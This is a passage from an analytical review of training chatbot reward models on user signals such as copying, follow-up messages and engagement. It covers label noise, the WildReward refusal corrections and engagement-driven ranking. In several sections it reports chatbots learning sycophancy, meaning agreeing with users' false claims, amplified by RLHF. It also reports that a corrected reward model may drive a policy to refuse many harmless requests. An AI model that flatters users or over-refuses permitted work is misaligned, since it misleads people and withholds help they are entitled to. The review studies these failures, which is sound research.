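Using R² also makes the naive method look worse than it may be. Suppose half of all responses are good and users copy 10% of those. A model that perfectly predicts the probability of copying gives every good response 0.1 and every bad one 0. It ranks every good response above every bad one, but its R² is −0.62, because 0.1 is far from the true label of 1. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the naive method shrank from about 0.65 when 10% of positives kept their labels to 0.10 when 90% did, as we would expect if much of the difference came from the scale of the predictions.

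The reinforcement learning results are better evidence, since GRPO compares responses to the same prompt and usually rescales their rewards. They suggest that ImplicitRM improved more than the scale of the rewards. But its lead over the best earlier method was only 0.02 on HarmBench, and the paper reports no margins of error.

The team also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

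| R² | Naive method | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Full ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

According to the paper's text, the first variant assumes that no unlabelled response is good, and the second stops the propensity network from learning. The paper's table swaps these descriptions, so it is unclear which part contributes more.

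The variant that never treats an unlabelled response as good has a more serious problem. Under the paper's formulas, it counts every unlabelled response as fully negative, so its reward model loss is the same as the naive method's. Yet both variants scored well above the naive method on every dataset. Something else must have differed, perhaps the training settings, and that difference may also explain some of the full method's advantage.

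Wang and colleagues interpret the drop in the other variant as evidence that propensities vary between responses. In their simulation, though, all good responses had the same propensity. A network frozen at the wrong value would reduce R² even if propensities did not vary.

The default language model was already a reward model, so its internal features probably distinguished good responses from bad ones before training began. The team repeated the test on the safety dataset with five general-purpose language models, and ImplicitRM still did much better than the naive method. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, its R² was 0.75, against 0.48 for the naive method. ImplicitRM's advantage therefore doesn't depend on starting from a reward model, at least for judging harm.

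ImplicitRM assumes that users never copy bad responses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real logs contain misclicks and leave them for future work. The correction makes such errors more harmful when propensity is low. Suppose users copy 1% of bad responses of each type. A correction that divides by propensity would estimate a 1.7% chance (0.01 / 0.6) that a bad coding answer is good, but a 20% chance (0.01 / 0.05) for a bad conversational reply.

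## Errors that are not random

Misclicks do little harm if they are equally common on every kind of response, because a constant error rate leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Errors that depend on a response's content do more harm, because a reward model can learn them from the labels.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 good responses, 1,000 of which are justified refusals of harmful requests, and 1,000 of the labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, about 100 of them are on refusals, and a well-fitted classifier gives refusals a 90% chance of a positive label, the same as other good responses. If users instead complain about every refusal and no other good response, the overall error rate is still 10%, but all 1,000 errors are on refusals and the classifier learns that refusing is always bad.

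### One error rate for every item

A common way to correct for these errors is to model them. *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data* (Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow, 2021) studies how well this works for distant supervision. A noise model is a table with a row for each true label and a column for each observed label. Each cell holds the probability that the labelling rule turns that true label into that observed label. If responses are either good or bad, the four cells are h, 1 − h, f and 1 − f. During training, the classifier predicts the true label, the noise model converts this into a prediction of the observed label, and the loss compares that prediction with the label in the log. After training, the developer uses the classifier alone.

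To fill in the table, a developer needs a small clean sample, meaning items that people have labelled carefully. The developer applies the automatic rule to the same items and counts how often each true label became each observed one. If people judge 100 responses to be good and users copied 10 of them, the estimate of h is 10%. Hedderich and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of a cell is

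M(1 − M) / n

where M is the true probability and n is the number of checked items with that true label. In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.9 / 100, or 0.0009, so the estimate is typically off by about 3 percentage points. Checking 400 good responses would halve that.

Because n counts only the items in one class, a random sample gives little information about rare classes. Hedderich and colleagues tested this on named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Only about 20,000 of the 217,000 words in their Estonian dataset belong to names. They labelled the text in seven versions, using lists of names from the Wikidata database and different amounts of manual effort. The least refined version found 18% of the true labels and the most refined 49%. On this data, random sampling made the noise model's error about three times as large as sampling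 a fixed number of items from each class. The classifier also performed worse when the noise model's error was larger, with a correlation of −0.96 or stronger.

Noise models improved the classifiers in most of these tests, but they would help a reward model less, because correcting for constant error rates does not change how it ranks responses. To change the ranking, a developer would need separate tables of error rates for refusals, code, conversation and so on, each with its own clean sample. Hedderich and colleagues leave the problem of errors that vary from item to item to future work.

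### Real errors and simulated ones

Much of the evidence for methods that tolerate wrong labels comes from datasets whose labels researchers corrupted at random. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NOISEBENCH*, tested whether random errors are a fair substitute for real ones. They used 5,885 sentences from news articles, again for named entity recognition, with one carefully corrected set of labels and six imperfect sets. The imperfect labels came from experts, crowdworkers (in two versions), a distant supervision rule, a combination of 16 weak sources, and the language model GPT-3.5.

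The distant labels had an error level of 31.3%, defined here as 100 minus their F-score against the correct labels. About two thirds of the errors were names the rule missed because its databases did not list them.

For each real set, Merdjanovska and colleagues also made a simulated one. They measured how often each pair of classes was confused in the real labels, then added errors at those rates in random places. This is the noise model that Hedderich and colleagues describe, with the real error rates. Comparing the two sets therefore shows how much it matters which items are mislabelled. For example, crowdworkers understandably marked "Swiss" as a location, while the simulation marked "Grand Prix" as one.

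| Source of labels | Real error level | F-score after training on real errors | F-score after training on simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Crowdworkers, best available label | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Crowdworkers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Distant supervision | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 |
| 16 weak sources | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 |

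Training on the correct labels gave an F-score of 94.0. Experts made few errors, but these lowered the score by 4.2 points, while a similar number of simulated errors lowered it by only 0.3. On average, real errors lowered the score by 2.5 points more than simulated ones. The true difference may be larger, since the simulated sets contained somewhat more errors than the real ones (39.2% against 31.3% for distant supervision). Real errors were not worse than simulated ones in the labels from the 16 weak sources.

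The two kinds of error also affected training differently. With simulated errors, the classifier at first matched the correct labels better than the corrupted ones and only later memorised the mistakes, whereas with real errors it fitted the wrong labels from the start. This makes sense if real errors follow patterns, since a classifier can learn those as easily as the task itself. It also makes the popular remedy of stopping training before memorisation begins less effective. Even when Merdjanovska and colleagues used the test set to choose the best moment to stop, the F-score for distant labels rose only from 70.8 to 71.8.

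Of six published methods for learning from wrong labels, only one did noticeably better than ordinary training on average, by 1.3 points. That method, from *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (2022), raised the score for distant labels to 75.8. Training only on sentences whose distant labels were all correct gave 83.1, but identifying those sentences required the true labels. Continuing training on a small amount of clean data gave 80.2. Results were similar on a smaller German version of the benchmark, where most methods did worse than ordinary training.

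These results come from marking names in news articles, so the numbers do not transfer to reward models. But the results are a reason to be cautious about tests such as ImplicitRM's, which hid positive labels at random.

### Sorting follow-up messages

A later study shows how errors that depend on content can affect a reward model. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on what users wrote after each response in WildChat. They kept English and Chinese conversations and used gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI, to sort 10,000 follow-up messages. It classified about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. In a sample the team read, 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous response.

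With so few positive messages, the team switched to a finer scale.

| Level of satisfaction | Example of a follow-up message | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "Okay, next question." | Left out |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
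| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

They also relabelled a neutral message as positive if it was close in meaning to a positive message no more than two turns away, because they assumed that a user who was happy just before or after was probably happy then too. This added about 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29%. The assumption held in 90% of the 20 cases they checked. The final dataset has 186,000 examples.

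The reward model learns from these labels by ordinal regression, which uses the order of the levels. For each response, it predicts the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is the sum of three ordinary classification losses, one for each probability, and the score is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. A label of 3 then gives a loss of −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.9, or about 0.72, while a label of 1 gives about 3.32 and pushes all three probabilities down. The score treats the levels as equally far apart, since each step up adds the same amount, but the loss does not make this assumption.

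Peng and colleagues trained two versions, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with eight reward models trained mostly on large collections of preference pairs. The table shows accuracy on standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | WildReward, 8 billion parameters | Best of the eight other models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
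| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward leads on PPE's test of factual correctness and on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model resists superficial features such as style and length. It is well behind on RewardBench. For a fixed amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

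WildReward was used to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Llama wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model did the scoring. So the labels WildReward learned from do contain useful information.

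It is less clear how much of that information came from users. Going by the team's figures, about 55,000 of the final labels are positive, or almost 30%. In the first sort, only about one clear reaction in 18 was positive, even though enthusiastic follow-up questions already counted. The relabelled neutral messages explain only part of the increase. Another likely source is an instruction that allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the response itself when a message was unclear, marking a very good response as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection. Peng and colleagues do not report how many labels came from this rule. They attribute WildReward's strength on correctness to users who complain about long, wrong answers, but gpt-oss-120b's judgement of those answers could have had the same effect.

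### How 572 labels changed the model

When the team read the follow-up messages, they noticed that users often objected after the chatbot had correctly refused a harmful request, which led to wrong negative labels. Similarly, Meta's users seldom gave hearts to valid refusals. To find the mislabelled exchanges, the team gave gpt-oss-120b the exchanges with negative labels and asked whether the chatbot had refused and whether the request was harmful. This corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data.

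They retrained the smaller model without this step, without the relabelled neutral messages, and without either. The next table shows accuracy on the normal part of RM-Bench. In the "refusal is right" pairs, one response refuses a harmful request and should score higher. In the "harmless request" pairs, the helpful answer should score higher.

| Training data | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Refusal is right | Harmless request |
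|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 79.3% | 75.6% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without corrected refusals | 80.0% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without relabelled neutral messages | 77.3% | 73.6% | 65.5% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 77.0% | 74.5% | 64.8% | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of 28.5% means the model had learned from the uncorrected data to score refusals lower even when refusing was right. Correcting the 572 labels raised this accuracy to 90.4% and hardly changed accuracy on chat, mathematics and code.

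The corrections were a tiny share of the dataset but probably a large share of its evidence about refusals. Labels on algebra or travel advice do not help a classifier decide whether the chatbot should refuse. Refusals also look alike, since most contain an apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help, so a classifier can easily recognise them and treat them as a group. If the dataset contained 1,000 refusals, all with negative labels, correcting 572 would raise the share of positive labels from 0% to 57%. (The paper does not give the real number of refusals.)

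The benchmark also magnifies small changes in score. Each safety pair sets a refusal against an answer, so a modest increase in the score of every refusal can reverse many comparisons at once. This seems to have happened with harmless requests, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. A model that had learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones would have improved on the harmful requests without losing so much accuracy on the harmless ones. WildReward seems to have learned partly to make that distinction and partly to score refusals higher in general.

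Peng and colleagues discuss the gain but not this loss. With harmful and harmless requests weighted equally, average accuracy rose from about 63% to 81%. But harmless requests are far more common in most products, and a policy trained on the corrected reward model might refuse many of them.

The result also looks fragile. Adding the relabelled neutral messages raised accuracy on justified refusals by 22 percentage points when the refusals had been corrected, but lowered it by 11 points when they had not. The team had not chosen those messages for any connection with refusals, and it reports only one run of each version.

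To correct the labels on refusals, gpt-oss-120b was given the request and the response but not the user's complaint, so the new labels reflect the model's judgement of what is harmful rather than the user's. That is defensible, because a developer may not want users to set the standard for safety. But it means that WildReward was trained on an AI annotator's labels for refusals, where the labels made the most difference. The check also covered only responses with negative labels. If a user thanked the chatbot for harmful instructions, the positive label stayed.

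### Combining several signals

Peng and colleagues used only follow-up messages. A developer who also records copying, regeneration and return visits might hope that the signals will correct each other's errors. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues developed a general method for this in *Data Programming* (2016). Developers write labelling functions, short programs that label an item positive or negative, or abstain. One function might look up a pair of names in a database, which is ordinary distant supervision, and another might search for a telling phrase. For a chatbot, one function might return "positive" if the user copied the response, and another "negative" if the user asked for a new one.

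The method then estimates how accurate each function is, without true labels, by finding the accuracies that best explain how often the functions agree and disagree. It uses these accuracies to calculate the probability that each item is positive, and trains a classifier on the probabilities. In three relation extraction projects, the method raised the F-score by an average of 2.34 points over an earlier approach, in which developers ranked the same rules and used the label from the first rule that produced one. The score improved even though the functions seldom overlapped in some projects. In the project based on news articles, only 1.38% of the items had more than one label.

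*Fast and Three-rious* (2020) shows how to measure accuracy without knowing any right answers, using three signals and a little algebra. Each signal is written as +1 or −1, and so is the true label. A signal's accuracy then corresponds to a, the average product of the signal and the true label. If the signal is right 70% of the time, a is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. Nobody can calculate a directly, because the log doesn't contain the true label.

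The developer can, however, calculate the average product of two signals. Call it c₁₂ for signals 1 and 2. If half of all responses are good and each signal is equally accurate on good and bad ones, c₁₂ is also the correlation between the signals. The method assumes that the signals are independent given the true label, meaning that among good responses, or among bad ones, an error in one signal makes an error in another no more likely. It follows that

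c₁₂ = a₁a₂,  c₁₃ = a₁a₃,  c₂₃ = a₂a₃

and therefore

a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose the signals are copying, praise and a return visit, each 70% accurate. If they are independent, each pair has a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The formula gives a₁² = 0.16, so a₁ is 0.4, which gives the correct accuracy of 70%. Because −0.4 would also fit, the developer has to assume that the signals are better than chance. With more than three signals, a developer can average the answers from all groups of three, as *Comprehensively identifying Long Covid articles with human-in-the-loop machine learning* (2022) explains.

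### When the signals share a cause

Now suppose that flattery influences all three signals. For four out of seven responses, users copy, praise and return if the response flatters them, and do none of these otherwise. In these cases, the signals match the response's quality 70% of the time. For the other responses, the signals are independent as before. Each signal is still 70% accurate, but every pair now has a correlation of 0.64. The formula gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8 and the method estimates the first signal's accuracy at 90%.

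| | Independent signals | Signals that share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of each signal | 70% | 70% |
| How often two signals agree | 58% | 82% |
| Correlation between two signals | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy that the method reports | 70% | 90% |
| Reported chance that a response with three positive signals is good | 93% | 99.9% |
| True chance that it is good | 93% | 75% |

The method treats agreement about flattery as agreement about quality. More data of the same kind would not reveal the error, because three independent signals with 90% accuracy would produce every combination of positives and negatives exactly as often as the observed signals do. A reward model trained on the resulting labels would score flattering responses as almost certainly good.

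Ratner and colleagues knew that labelling functions often depend on each other, and let developers specify which ones do. In a project to find disease names in text, this improved the F-score by 2.3 points. Developers don't always know about the dependencies, so *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) presents a method for discovering them from the data. It notes that sources are often strongly correlated because they share data or a labelling strategy. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, found that modelling too many dependencies to be safe can also cause substantial errors, even when the chosen structure seems sensible.

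The same problem has reappeared with language models that grade responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company, so using several providers does not guarantee independence. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats influences such as a shared preference for long answers as hidden variables, and tries to separate them from quality without true labels. This reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. But *VoirDire* (2026) points out that CARE depends on assumptions about the structure of the data, and proposes making controlled changes to see how the judges' scores shift. A chatbot developer could do something similar by showing some users a plain answer and others a flattering version of it. If copying, praise and return visits all rose with the flattery,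 the developer would know that all three share a cause.

Ratner and colleagues' guarantees also require that, once we know how the labelling functions have labelled an item, its content gives no further information about its true label. User logs are likely to violate this condition, and refusals in WildChat clearly do. Among responses that drew a complaint, one that refused a harmful request is much more likely to be good than one that gave the wrong formula. Adding more signals doesn't help if users react badly to justified refusals in every way the log records.

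### Rules for spotting a bored user

In *HERALD*, Liang, Liang and Yu (2021) used several rules to detect when users were losing interest in a chatbot. They labelled a user as disengaged if the latest message complained about the chatbot, expressed dislike of the topic, asked to stop or change the subject, or ended with something like "I don't know". Matching any one rule was enough for the label, so the method didn't estimate how accurate each rule was. They tested it on spoken conversations about films and on typed conversations.

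Some of the errors were close to random. In one conversation, a user said they didn't want to talk about movies anymore, but the speech recognition software dropped the word "don't", so the rules missed the request. Another error depended on content. The chatbot called a film terrible, and the user disagreed and called it fantastic. The rules matched the word "disagree" and labelled this enthusiastic user as disengaged. A policy trained on labels like these would learn to avoid opinions that users might dispute, even though a good argument about a film is a sign of interest.

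To correct the labels, Liang and colleagues used conversations that experts had annotated by hand, 67 for the spoken dataset and 52 for the typed one. They entered each automatically labelled message twice, once with each label, and estimated how much adding each copy to the training data would improve predictions on the annotated conversations, averaged over many possible training sets. They then removed the copies for which this average, called the Shapley value, was negative. This kept labels that agreed with the experts' labels on similar messages.

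| Balanced accuracy | Spoken conversations | Typed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The rules themselves | 78.3% | 76.6% |
| Classifier trained only on the expert labels | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Classifier trained on the rules' labels | 80.6% | 78.8% |
| Classifier trained on both | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| Classifier trained on the repaired labels | 86.2% | 86.2% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on engaged users and the accuracy on disengaged users. The classifier trained on the rules' labels did slightly better than the rules themselves, just as Snow and colleagues' classifier did better than WordNet. Adding the expert labels to the training data helped little, but using them to find mistakes helped a lot. Annotation took less than an hour per dataset, though the spoken dataset was so small that the experts annotated one conversation for every four in the training set.

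### How much clean data is enough

Most methods for learning from weak labels use some clean data, often without drawing attention to it. *Meta Self-Refinement* warns that training on weak labels alone can lead to unlimited error, and explicitly assumes a small clean validation set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) tested how much such methods depend on clean validation data and found that they failed without it. Training directly on the clean examples was often enough to do better than the elaborate methods, with about ten examples per class.

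That conclusion seems to depend on the task. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested harder, more realistic problems and found that it took over 1,000 clean labels to match weak supervision. It also found that a simple majority vote combined the sources as well as methods that estimate each source's accuracy. Liang and colleagues' results fall between the two. Expert labels alone did worse than the rules, but using the same labels to correct the rules' mistakes brought the largest gain. Judging whether a response is good is arguably closer to the harder tasks, so ten examples per class would probably be too few for a reward model.

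The choice of clean examples also matters. According to *Weaker Than You Think*, the most useful ones contradict the weak labels, and a random sample may contain very few of these. In WildReward's data, 1,000 examples chosen at random would include only about three of the 572 mislabelled refusals. Peng and colleagues checked the quality of their dataset by reading 100 examples and saw little noise. If they had done this before correcting the refusals, they would have had a 73% chance of drawing no mislabelled refusals. A developer would learn more by sampling refusals separately, along with other responses that users may dislike for being right, such as corrections of a user's mistake.

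## Whether an action expresses a judgement

Freebase recorded the facts that a relation extractor should output, but a log of user actions records only what users did, even if it has no mislabelled refusals or missing reactions. A developer who wants good answers therefore needs a reason to think that actions such as copying correlate with answer quality.

### The argument for trusting actions

The usual reason is an argument with three premises:

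1. Users act on what they prefer.
2. What they prefer at that moment is what they would endorse on reflection.
3. What they would endorse on reflection is what a developer should reward.

If all three hold, a developer can treat an action as a judgement of quality.

There are good reasons to treat a user's action as a judgement. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter knows which job it is for and which of the achievements in it are exaggerated, while an annotator has to guess, following guidelines that somebody else wrote. A programmer who keeps a bad suggestion also has to deal with the bug, whereas an annotator who picks the worse of two answers loses very little. Economists often trust behaviour over survey answers for related reasons. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* that what people say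 they want may not predict what they do, and that the survey itself can influence their answers. Logs also cover more kinds of people than an annotation team does, and WildReward improved when its feedback came from more users, even with the amount of data held fixed.

### Actions as evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the argument a formal version. They had robots in mind, but the idea is general. Any behaviour counts as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to pick the better ones. If option c leads to an outcome worth r(c), the probability that the person chooses it is

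P(c) = e^(k·r(c)) / (sum of e^(k·r) over all the options)

Here k measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At k = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high k they almost always pick it. When the options are two responses and k = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The developer then uses Bayes' rule to treat the action as evidence of what the person values. They start with a probability for each possible account of those values, multiply it by the chance of the observed action under that account, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

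An annotator sees both options, but a user who copies an answer isn't shown a list of alternatives, so the developer has to work out what else the user might have done. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person switching off a robot. The person could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that the person preferred it to stop. They also cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot based on how its performance compared with their expectations. A user may likewise give a decent answer a thumbs-down if they expected a much better one.

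A wrong guess about the alternative can change the conclusion considerably. Suppose k is 1 and a programmer accepts a code suggestion that was equally likely to be good (worth 1 to the programmer) or bad (worth −1).

| What the programmer would otherwise have done | Chance of accepting good code | Chance of accepting bad code | Chance that accepted code is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written the code by hand (worth 0) | 73% | 27% | 73% |
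| Missed a deadline (worth −2) | 95% | 73% | 57% |

A programmer in a hurry accepts most suggestions, so their acceptance is much weaker evidence of their judgement. Jeon and colleagues warn that a developer who can't observe the options a person chose from may get them wrong, and that a robot with a wrong model of the person can infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

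### Qualities that users cannot see

People can act only on qualities they notice, which is probably why Meta's heart model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. A user who can't tell whether an answer is correct is equally likely to thank the chatbot either way, so the thanks are not evidence of accuracy.

The closest experimental evidence comes from crowdworkers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, one response corrected the user and explained the mistake, and another agreed persuasively. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

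The test was hard because the team had used a reward model to pick each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts. But the crowdworkers had advantages over most users, since they did not hold the mistaken belief themselves and could compare the agreeing response with a correct one.

A user's decision to keep a response is a more reliable label when mistakes show up quickly. A broken spreadsheet formula produces an error immediately, so a user who keeps the formula has probably seen it work. Bad tax advice may cause no trouble for a year, and a wrong date in a history essay may never cause any. Developers can wait for later evidence, such as whether an edit is still in the code after a week, but this delays the labels, and other events may affect them in the meantime.

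### Impulse and reflection

Even when users can see what they are getting, they may choose things they later regret. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to the host of a party. A guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl held salad, the host could safely refill it. In their model, this problem arises even though the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so advertising revenue isn't the cause.

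They describe a user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective. The user looks at one item after another. The reflective self wants n items on average, each worth v, and values the time at W per item because there are other things to do. After each item, there is a chance p that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. This adds p / (1 − p) unwanted items on average, so

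session length = n + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = n(v − W) − W·p / (1 − p)

The table takes v = 1.5 and W = 1 and compares two changes to the same platform.

| | Items wanted | Chance of an impulsive next item | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More interesting content | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More compulsive content | 5 | 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |

Both changes lengthen the session from five items to seven, but one makes the user better off and the other removes most of the benefit. Session length alone can't distinguish them. If the platform keeps making its content more compulsive, sessions keep getting longer until p reaches 5/7 and the net benefit is zero. Beyond that point the reflective self stops visiting, so sessions are longest just before the user quits.

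The same ambiguity arises when a chatbot developer labels responses by whether the conversation continues, as the Chai team did. The model applies less to copying a paragraph into a report, which people rarely do on impulse.

Milli and colleagues measured how much engagement and stated wishes can differ. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

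Users wanted the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Yet in Twitter's own randomised tests, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the platform.

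The differences are modest, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. A survey answer also isn't quite the same as a considered judgement, because people may be reluctant to admit they enjoy angry tweets. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that engagement simply reveals what users want.

Some actions seem to fit people's values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with a language model's ratings of the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts users followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For posts that the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15.

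The team then compared participants' values with those in the posts they acted on over 24 hours. The correlations were between 0.22 and 0.41 for likes and reposts, but for replies they were −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. One explanation is that people often reply to argue. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, which might help explain why the algorithm promoted posts that users disagreed with. The team recorded only 961 actions, about 7% of them replies, so the evidence on replies is thin. Still, it suggests that a like is a safer label than a further message, because a user may keep writing to a chatbot out of annoyance.

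### Harm to other people

Even if a developer could learn which responses each user would endorse on reflection, it still might not be right to reward them. A landlord may be entirely satisfied, after careful thought, with a letter that misleads a tenant about the law, and the log does not include the tenant's opinion of the letter.

The Twitter study illustrates this on a larger scale. Participants felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) after reading political tweets chosen by the algorithm than after reading the most recent ones. Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the tweets each person said they wanted. It was less hostile overall, but almost entirely because it dropped hostile tweets about the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side hardly changed, so replacing engagement with stated preferences gave readers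 more of what they wanted but did little for the people under attack.

The researchers also added a small rule that ranked the less hostile of two tweets higher when a user had rated them equally. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. But the researchers chose this rule, not the users. Chatbot developers make a similar choice when they add a separate safety reward, as Meta did alongside its reward for hearts. An annotator can take the tenant's side if the guidelines require it, which is one advantage of having others write them.

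### Annotators have biases too

Supporters of user feedback can reply that paid annotators are not neutral. In the classic study, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 describe the difference between each pair of responses using 23 features. They then fitted a model that predicted the annotators' choices from these features. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

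But agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong, and that analysis did not separate agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them in three datasets, using a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture differences in values, annotators from five countries chose among four responses.

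The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | Real users (Chatbot Arena) | Five-country annotators (Community Alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
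| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Crowdworkers and real users hardly differed on valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, users strongly preferred the response that took their side, crowdworkers preferred it only slightly, and the five-country annotators leaned towards the other response. Users' preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes claims, while crowdworkers' fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

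Annotators have biases, but this doesn't make user logs a better source. People seem to have more trouble accepting correction when they are judging answers to their own claims, as everyone in a user log is. The comparison is imperfect because the datasets contain different prompts and responses, and because an Arena vote is still a stated choice rather than a by-product of use. Developers can also do more about annotators' biases, because users select themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative groups of annotators and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correcting.

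Even a slight bias matters in either source, because training magnifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. In the simplest case, every response that agrees with a false claim scores g higher than every response that corrects it. If a share s of the original policy's responses agree, the share after training is

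s·e^(g/β) / (s·e^(g/β) + 1 − s)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, g is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. If 20% of responses agreed before training and β is 0.1, about 65% agree afterwards. With real reward models, scores vary within each group, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing responses with very high scores can be enough to cause an increase even if agreeing responses score lower on average.

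### Checking one action against another

Developers often defend a label by showing that it predicts another user action. Meta's team, for example, chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. This check can expose a bad label, since an action that predicts users will leave is a poor sign of satisfaction, but it can't show that the action expresses a judgement of quality, because coming back is also only a user action.

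In Kleinberg's model, the reflective self decides whether to visit at all, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session. But the user returns as long as the net benefit is above zero, so retention doesn't show how large the benefit is. In the earlier example, compulsive content cut the benefit from 2.5 to 0.5, and the user would have kept coming back in both cases. A developer would have seen longer sessions and unchanged retention, and might reasonably have concluded that the change was an improvement.

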